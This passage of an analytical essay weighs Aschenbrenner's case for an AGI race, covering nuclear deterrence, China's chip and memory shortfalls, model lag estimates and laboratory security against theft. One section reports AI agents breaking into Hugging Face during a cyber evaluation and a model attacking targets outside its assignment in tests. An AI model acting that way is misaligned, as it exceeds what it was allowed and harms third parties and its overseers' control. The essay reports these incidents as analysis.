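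Biddle acknowledges that a simulation is not a battle, and other scholars disagreed with him. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own in the Gulf War. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press had explained a lopsided victory but not why the coalition lost so few soldiers, at less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Aschenbrenner's argument requires low losses as well as victory, because he claims that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, credits the training of US and British ground troops as well as their equipment.

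If Biddle is right, a competent opponent could blunt a 20-year lead by digging in and coordinating by radio. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would supply skill as well as equipment, so if machines planned the attack and did the shooting, the leader's edge in skill would grow along with its edge in technology. He could also argue that some gaps are too wide for discipline to close, since the best-drilled army of 1914 would have lost badly to the coalition of 1991. These answers are reasonable, but the Gulf War can't confirm them because nobody has fought a war between machines and people.

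### How quickly an invention becomes power

The coalition also had its weapons in service, with crews trained to use them. Reaching that stage takes much longer than inventing a weapon. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, notes that the United States first used guided munitions in the Vietnam War. It took about five decades before virtually every munition its air force and navy fired was guided, and most of its land munitions still aren't.

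The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on this kind of delay. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy because it had more engineers who could put new manufacturing methods to work in ordinary firms. Japan's success in electronics in the 1980s convinced many people that it would overtake the United States, but it didn't, which Ding attributes to Americans' wider use of computers.

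Applied to AI, Ding's theory implies that a few months' lead at a few laboratories matters much less than how many firms, agencies and military units can use the technology well. It also implies that a rival would have years to copy the invention. Ding studies economic growth over generations, so his cases bear more directly on the industrial explosion Aschenbrenner predicts than on any single weapon.

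Superintelligence might be an exception to this pattern because it could help with its own adoption. In Ding's cases, people with the right skills were scarce, and superintelligence would supply skilled workers by the million. A capable AI system could redesign a factory, write the manuals and answer the operators' questions. Aschenbrenner relies on the same idea when he describes AI as a remote worker that a company could employ like any other colleague.

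This answer works best for jobs done entirely on a computer. People would still have to build the first robots in existing factories, and commanders would have to trust weapons they had never used. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if a breakthrough came overnight, testing it, rewriting military doctrine and changing bureaucratic routines would take far longer, especially where a mistake could start a nuclear war. If he is right, superintelligence would change software faster than armies, and hacking would be the most credible way for a lead of months to matter.

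### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

A country that loses every conventional battle can still destroy its enemy's cities if it has nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can force very little on it. So an industrial explosion would not bring dominance by itself. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this but thinks superintelligence would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage weapons before launch, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

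Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. Press explains that second strikes are hard to prevent because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, easy to deliver, and so destructive that an attacker has to eliminate nearly all of them. If an attacker could find and destroy each of a rival's 200 launchers with 99% reliability, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13%. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 99.95% reliability against each launcher.

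In practice the attempts to destroy launchers wouldn't be independent, because one flaw in the method could spare dozens of them at once. The attacker would mainly need to know whether the whole method worked, but could not rehearse the attack on the real target. The number of targets is also growing. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China's deployed arsenal to grow from about 350 warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

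Submarines are the hardest targets in a strike meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. The defender could respond with decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or by keeping its submarines in guarded waters near home. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

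AI should be more useful against launchers that move by road. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and machine learning already sorts such data well. But a defender can hide launchers under netting, build dummies or drive the real ones faster. These measures are cheap, like the trenches in Biddle's simulation, and a country can take them without AI as good as the attacker's.

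On missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which he says defenders stopped 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions. Israel is also much smaller than the United States. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, so an attacker can overwhelm a defence at lower cost. Aschenbrenner's robot factories could reverse that cost advantage, but a rival would see the defences going up and have time to respond. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critique from June 2024, pointed out that the rival might also be tempted to strike before the defences were ready.

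Other specialists think nuclear forces are more exposed than this account suggests. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensing are making it harder for states to protect their arsenals. The Belfer Center's summary of that article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. It adds that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Snyder and Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for extending their conclusion to American missile submarines.

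Even Lieber and Press claim much less than Aschenbrenner. They say states can still deploy arsenals in ways that survive a first strike, though weaker countries will find this increasingly difficult. Their evidence suggests that a large lead in AI might let a country disarm a small nuclear power, but it gives much less reason to expect this against Russia or the larger Chinese force that the Pentagon projects.

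Academics and military planners disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a nuclear arsenal is worthless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American planners have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an enemy who believes the other side has such an advantage may back down. By the planners' reasoning, a lead in AI could give a country more leverage without making it safe from retaliation.

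Even if a government could win such a war, a person would still have to decide to start it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported finding every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then risk the country on that report. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked attack.

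A very fast intelligence explosion would weaken several of these objections, because countermeasures take time. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the 1950s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that dangerous windows could open if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. They worry most about software that makes better use of intelligence a country already collects, since a rival might not notice the breakthrough. But Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI could also make deception more effective, and that parts of the search may be too hard for any computer.

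### What AI systems have done so far

Hacking is the part of Aschenbrenner's forecast with the most evidence behind it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR studied a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its cyber risk scale.

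The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The result is evidence of growing skill, but it also gives military commanders a reason to distrust the model as a weapon, because a system that picks its own targets in a test could do the same in a crisis with a nuclear power.

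Luisa Rodriguez recorded her interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani in November 2025, before any of these results. Winter-Levy already considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's nuclear command network, though he found the danger hard to assess. The events of 2026 make that concern more serious, but disabling a nuclear power's command system is much harder than breaking into a company. Governments defend those networks more heavily than almost any others and build in backups that use different software or none at all. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. An attacker would also be relying on malicious code tested only on a model of the network, and the model's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a highly secret system.

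The rest of the forecast, including robot armies, oceans where submarines can't hide and a reliable shield against missiles, is extrapolated from an intelligence explosion that hasn't happened. Even if it does happen, a country might have a chance to launch a paralysing cyberattack years before it had the factories or sensors to survive the retaliation.

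## Estimating how close China is and whether it is racing

AGI's potential to decide wars is a reason to hurry only if a rival could build it too. Aschenbrenner thinks China could, and that it will try once its leaders take AGI seriously. In mid-2024 he rated the best Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American companies and noted that some borrowed heavily from American open-weight releases. But he thought China had a clear way to compete, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

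### The case that China can compete

SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, can make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the class Nvidia used for its A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC made on that process, performed about as well as an A100 and cost around $17,000. Nvidia's newer H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. Aschenbrenner therefore estimated that China paid two to three times as much as the United States for the same computing power.

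He thought a determined state could afford that. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors account for only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost three times as much, the data centre would cost only about a fifth to a quarter more.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters before chips did. A trillion-dollar cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew and new projects waited years for permits.

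Aschenbrenner expected Western laboratories to be well ahead on algorithms, perhaps by as much as they would gain from a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought China could simply steal the methods, or the finished model weights.

Some people object that stolen methods are of little use without tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Aschenbrenner accepts that running a huge training job takes such skill, but says Chinese engineers already have it because they train their own large models. In his view, they would lack only the recipe, including the model's architecture and the formulas for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. He thinks someone could explain that in a one-hour call.

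### Enough silicon, too little memory

Aschenbrenner was right that a 7-nanometre process can produce useful AI chips, and SMIC could make a lot of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that for Huawei's Ascend line, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, according to an estimate by the bank JP Morgan cited in Tom's Hardware, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

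The worse shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Huawei still got its HBM from abroad, and asked in a footnote why the US government allowed it. The government tightened its export controls that December. Since then, Chinese companies have bought foreign HBM on the grey market at higher prices, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters reporting. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume.

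Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the chips to have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about new memory factories, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

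These figures compare two companies rather than two countries. They leave out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and the Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories already own. For the United States, they leave out Google's processors but include Nvidia chips that go abroad. But the gap is roughly 25 to 1, and none of these corrections is likely to close it.

China also gets worse value for money than it did in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, if the Huawei chip costs $20,000. CNews reports that Huawei has since raised the price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. At that price the gap is more than sixfold, though only about twofold for work that depends on memory speed. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, which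 is close to Epoch AI's figure. Both forecasts rely on the companies' published plans.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It already links 384 into one system and plans to link 8,192 this year. In September it moved up the launch of its next chip to early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and together they would have about as much raw computing power as 80,000 H100s.

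Training a model is harder than running one. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Aschenbrenner's reply about tacit knowledge looks weaker here. Chinese engineers know how to train large models, but they learned on American chips, and that knowledge was not enough to train one on Huawei's. They may learn in time, because laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix the faults in Huawei's software.

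### Export controls and electricity

The United States has meanwhile loosened one part of its controls. Forkast reports that since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered export licences case by case for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, falls below those limits. Sellers must meet six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments. Forkast judges that these conditions have made it commercially untenable for Nvidia to sell its most advanced hardware in China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said its business there has dropped to zero. Beijing has also reportedly discouraged H200 imports, which leaves more of the market to Huawei.

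China still leads in energy infrastructure, according to Stanford University's annual survey of AI, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But that power is useful for AI only if China has enough chips to use it. Aschenbrenner estimates that a 100-gigawatt cluster would hold the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. Huawei's 2026 output would fill less than 1% of it, and at the optimistic 2030 rate, filling it would take six to eight years. Cheap power does let China use less efficient chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

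### Better models than the chips would suggest

Chinese models have come much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips have. Epoch AI estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot AI used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 16 times higher. Yet Kimi scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference of about four months of progress at the recent rate. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 147 with more than 100 times Kimi's compute, also by a speculative estimate.

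These numbers are hard to reconcile with an American advantage in algorithms equivalent to having 10 or 100 times the compute. They also somewhat overstate the Chinese laboratories' abilities, because a follower knows which approaches worked and can skip many of the failed experiments.

### How to measure a lag

China's lag in months is how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is today. Epoch AI calculated this for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. An estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will therefore show a smaller lag than the average.

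In a newer analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026 and found that the open models lagged by four months. It rescored the models many times on resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the reruns. When it required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is also about six months of progress.

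The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills and estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag in months |
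|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, many tests | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, many tests | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the frontier, cyber tasks only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |

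The Decoder adds that CAISI's report shows the gap widening while independent measurements show it roughly constant, and it suspects a political agenda. An American agency does have an interest in American models looking good, but the choice of tests can also produce a difference. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Even an unbiased evaluator would therefore find a longer lag using private tests.

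None of these figures measures the gap between the two countries' best systems. Open-weight models do not include all Chinese models, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest closed. American companies also hold models back. Anthropic released its most capable model, Mythos, only to selected organizations, so for a time the American lead was longer than a comparison of public releases showed.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

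After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, commentators began to say that China no longer lagged behind the United States in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

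The broader results were less dramatic. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12. It ranked third on the independent Artificial Analysis index, behind those two. Government testers found it well behind the leading American models at writing software exploits, though CAISI cautions that its own cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. American companies have also released stronger models since July, including GPT-6 Astra.

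The weak cyber result matters because of a dispute over distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A laboratory that trains on another model's answers can copy only the abilities that appear in those answers, and American companies restrict their models' help with advanced hacking. A distilled model would therefore probably do well at ordinary coding and badly at exploits, as Kimi K3 does. But a model trained without distillation would probably show the same pattern if its developers had not worked on hacking, so the test scores can't settle the accusation.

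If Chinese laboratories do depend on distillation, their lag is short partly because American companies sell access to their best models. Chinese laboratories could not distill automated researchers that a company kept for its own use. The lag might then grow just when Aschenbrenner thinks a lead matters most, unless China stole the technology instead.

### What Beijing says it wants

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the Chinese government is mostly trying to spread AI through the economy rather than to reach superintelligence first. The official "AI Plus" programme calls for wide use of AI in industry, services, government and science. Under the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, the government is to buy and lease computing power, evaluate models and monitor risks. State-owned companies are building large computing platforms for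 others to use. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". It finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the country's military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon already use American models.

On this reading, Beijing has a practical reason not to run the laboratories itself, because they depend on elite engineers who could leave. Official documents emphasize pay, talent and support for private firms. The policy also resembles the one implied by Ding's theory of diffusion. Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is consistent with this reading too, since a government racing to AGI would presumably want every H200 it could get, and Beijing has preferred to build up Huawei.

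Spending gives the same impression. The Stanford survey counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China, so the ratio for total spending is probably well below that.

Other analysts do see a race. The Cairo Review, which disagrees with them, describes a school of thought among former Biden officials and researchers linked to RAND that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. It also says American analysts often regard China's private laboratories as already nationalized in all but name. Those who see a race can point out that Beijing wants Huawei to replace Nvidia at home and is backing a campaign to export Chinese AI technology. A government can also pursue adoption and frontier models together, because many of the chips it buys for hospitals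 and factories could train a large model if priorities changed. Public plans would also be unlikely to mention a secret programme.

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as American executives do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called superintelligence the ultimate goal in a speech in September 2025. These statements of company ambition show only that Beijing would find willing partners if it wanted a race.

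### Whether Beijing will wake up when Washington does

Aschenbrenner expects the events that alarm Washington to also show Chinese leaders what being behind would mean. He compares China with Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He acknowledges that the Chinese Communist Party might instead decide AI threatens its rule and stifle it with regulation, but he would not count on it.

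AI revenue and automated coding have grown enormously since Aschenbrenner wrote. China has responded with industrial planning and a push for its own chips, but it has not announced a crash programme for AGI, and its leading laboratories still compete with one another. This is some evidence against the idea that AI progress will automatically prompt China to race for AGI, though he could reply that the most alarming events are yet to come.

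The Cairo Review lists events that might push Beijing to tighten control of its laboratories, including a crisis over Taiwan, a laboratory defying official guidance, a serious safety incident and the loss of control over computing power held abroad. Perhaps the most important would be evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Even then, the Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any seizure.

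That last trigger is close to the awakening Aschenbrenner describes, but it makes Beijing's behaviour partly a response to Washington's. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the US National Security Agency, as proof that the American state will command its laboratories when it needs to. The Project would be far stronger proof. Aschenbrenner would answer that Chinese leaders will notice superintelligence coming whether or not Washington takes charge, so Washington would gain little by holding back. He may be right about the final stage. But his plan calls for the government to start early, which could bring on a Chinese effort that might otherwise have come years later or been milder.

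A late start would hurt China more than Aschenbrenner's comparison with Google implies, because Google already had the chips. If AGI arrived in 2027 or 2028, Beijing would be starting to race when Huawei was making the equivalent of about a million H100s a year. If AGI arrived in the 2030s, China's memory factories would have had time to grow. Aschenbrenner argues for urgency because he expects AGI soon, but a short timeline also gives China less time to build its own computing base. Stealing model weights would let China skip training, but it would still need chips to run every copy of an automated researcher.

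## Securing the laboratories against theft

China lacks enough chips to match American training runs, which makes stealing the results more attractive. Aschenbrenner judged in mid-2024 that the leading laboratories protected their work little better than an ordinary start-up does. He considers that weakness almost enough by itself to justify The Project.

### Weights and methods

The laboratories hold two things worth stealing: the weights of their trained models and the algorithmic secrets they will use to build the next ones. Aschenbrenner thinks stolen weights will matter enormously in a few years but mattered little in 2024, when a thief would have got only GPT-4. He most fears the theft of the first model that can do AI research, because China could run copies of it and start its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind. The United States would then be under pressure to skip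 safety work to stay ahead.

Aschenbrenner considers protecting algorithmic methods more urgent than protecting model weights, because the laboratories are now inventing the methods they will use in every later training run. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a two-year lead is equivalent to having a cluster ten times larger, and a four-year lead to having one a hundred times larger, which matches the range he gives. He guesses that US export controls raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, and one year's worth of leaked methods would offset that increase.

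Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND, also put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. They add that a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, a qualification that matters for China.

Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few servers. A method exists in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it, and a short conversation may be enough to reveal it. Aschenbrenner complained that researchers discussed their work at San Francisco parties, that passers-by could look through office windows, and that thousands of employees who had undergone almost no background checks knew the most important secrets. Friends told him that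 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent job offers to nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual benchmark for laboratory security. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

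| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider's access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
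| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits, built into hardware, on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation from other networks, supervised access for everyone |

The fourth-level limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. One terabyte would take more than three years to leave at 10 kilobytes a second. But a public chatbot that sends text to 100,000 people at once might need 40 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in about seven hours. RAND's experts argued over whether a company could use such limits without crippling its legitimate business.

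The conflict between security and selling access is sharper at the fifth level. RAND found that off-the-shelf products could not yet protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company that put its best model behind fifth-level defences could use it for its own research, but could not sell access in the usual way until someone invented better hardware to protect it.

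RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Engineers can now work from a draft, the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centres.

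### What only a government could supply

Aschenbrenner calls RAND's report the best public resource on the subject, and his own list of security measures overlaps with its recommendations. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would have the guards and surveillance of a secure military base. He would protect the machines that run the models in the same way as those that train them, because both hold the weights. Researchers would work in secure rooms of the kind governments use for classified material, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The National Security Agency (NSA) would keep trying to break in, to find weak points before an attacker did.

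Aschenbrenner says the laboratories can be secured against theft by states only with government help, because a company cannot threaten leakers with prison or match the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He bases a stronger claim on one unnamed "high-level security expert", who estimates that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thinks only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft to single digits.

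That estimate is weak support for such a large conclusion. Aschenbrenner gives no reasoning for it and doesn't say what period it covers, which matters because China could try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. RAND, with a much larger group of experts, claims less even for SL5, which it defines as security that could "plausibly" stop "most" top-priority operations. If RAND's most pessimistic experts are right, The Project would lose its secrets too.

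### The Google engineer

Aschenbrenner uses the best-documented theft of AI secrets as his example. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. For about a year, starting in May 2022, he copied text from confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

According to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the engineer took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, telling investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge while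 he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught him only because he was careless in other ways, such as starting a conspicuous company in China.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the indictment in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

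In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding, at the time of the thefts, knew or intended that they would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

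The case supports Aschenbrenner's view that the laboratories' defences are weak. He thought Google's were probably the best of any AI company's, yet a man evaded them for a year using a note-taking application. The short sentence also supports his point that companies have little to threaten leakers with.

But the case gives little support to The Project. Ding was a disloyal employee, the kind of attacker that RAND's third level is meant to stop, and the court did not find that he was working for a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include controls on copying and pasting among their third-level measures, and they think companies could probably reach that level and still be recognizable as companies. Ding also took plans for computing infrastructure, not weights or the recipe for training a model.

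### Whether the breakthroughs leaked

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Ding's thefts ended in spring 2023, so they don't fulfill the prediction.

The most alarming account from that period is *America's Superintelligence Project*, for which Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists on behalf of the firm Gladstone AI. They write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Most laboratories had improved their security somewhat by April 2025, but Harris and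 Harris judged that they had not done enough to keep ahead of Chinese spying.

These claims deserve attention but are hard to check, because the insiders are anonymous and the published version blacks out several passages. Its public examples include Ding, phishing emails to OpenAI staff and the theft of an encryption key from Microsoft. None involved the theft of a breakthrough in training methods. The laboratories have had other security failures since, including in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, but that break-in is not evidence of Chinese theft.

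The lack of public proof isn't strong evidence against the forecast either. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't tell a well-run theft from no theft, so the forecast may remain unproven for years.

Reasoning models allow a partial test of Aschenbrenner's concern about theft. He expected the next advance to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, and he wanted to keep them from China. DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025, seven months after the essays appeared. China therefore had this breakthrough about as soon as he feared, but it may not have needed spies to get it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice in a finished product and work out for themselves.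 They credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to innovations in its algorithms.

Chinese laboratories come close to American ones with far less computing power, and it is unclear whether leaks or their own research explain this. If leaks closed the gap, better security is already late for the current generation of methods. If Chinese researchers found the methods themselves, the secrets were less valuable than Aschenbrenner thought. Better security against theft also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of another.

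### Governments lose secrets too

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record on security is imperfect. His examples of successful spying include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government's personnel office, the kind of records that intensive vetting would produce. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

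The Manhattan Project leaked as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Los Alamos had guards, censors and a remote site in the New Mexico desert, but these did not stop a trusted scientist from passing on secrets. The precedent is especially troubling for a plan to protect methods, because people can memorize them.

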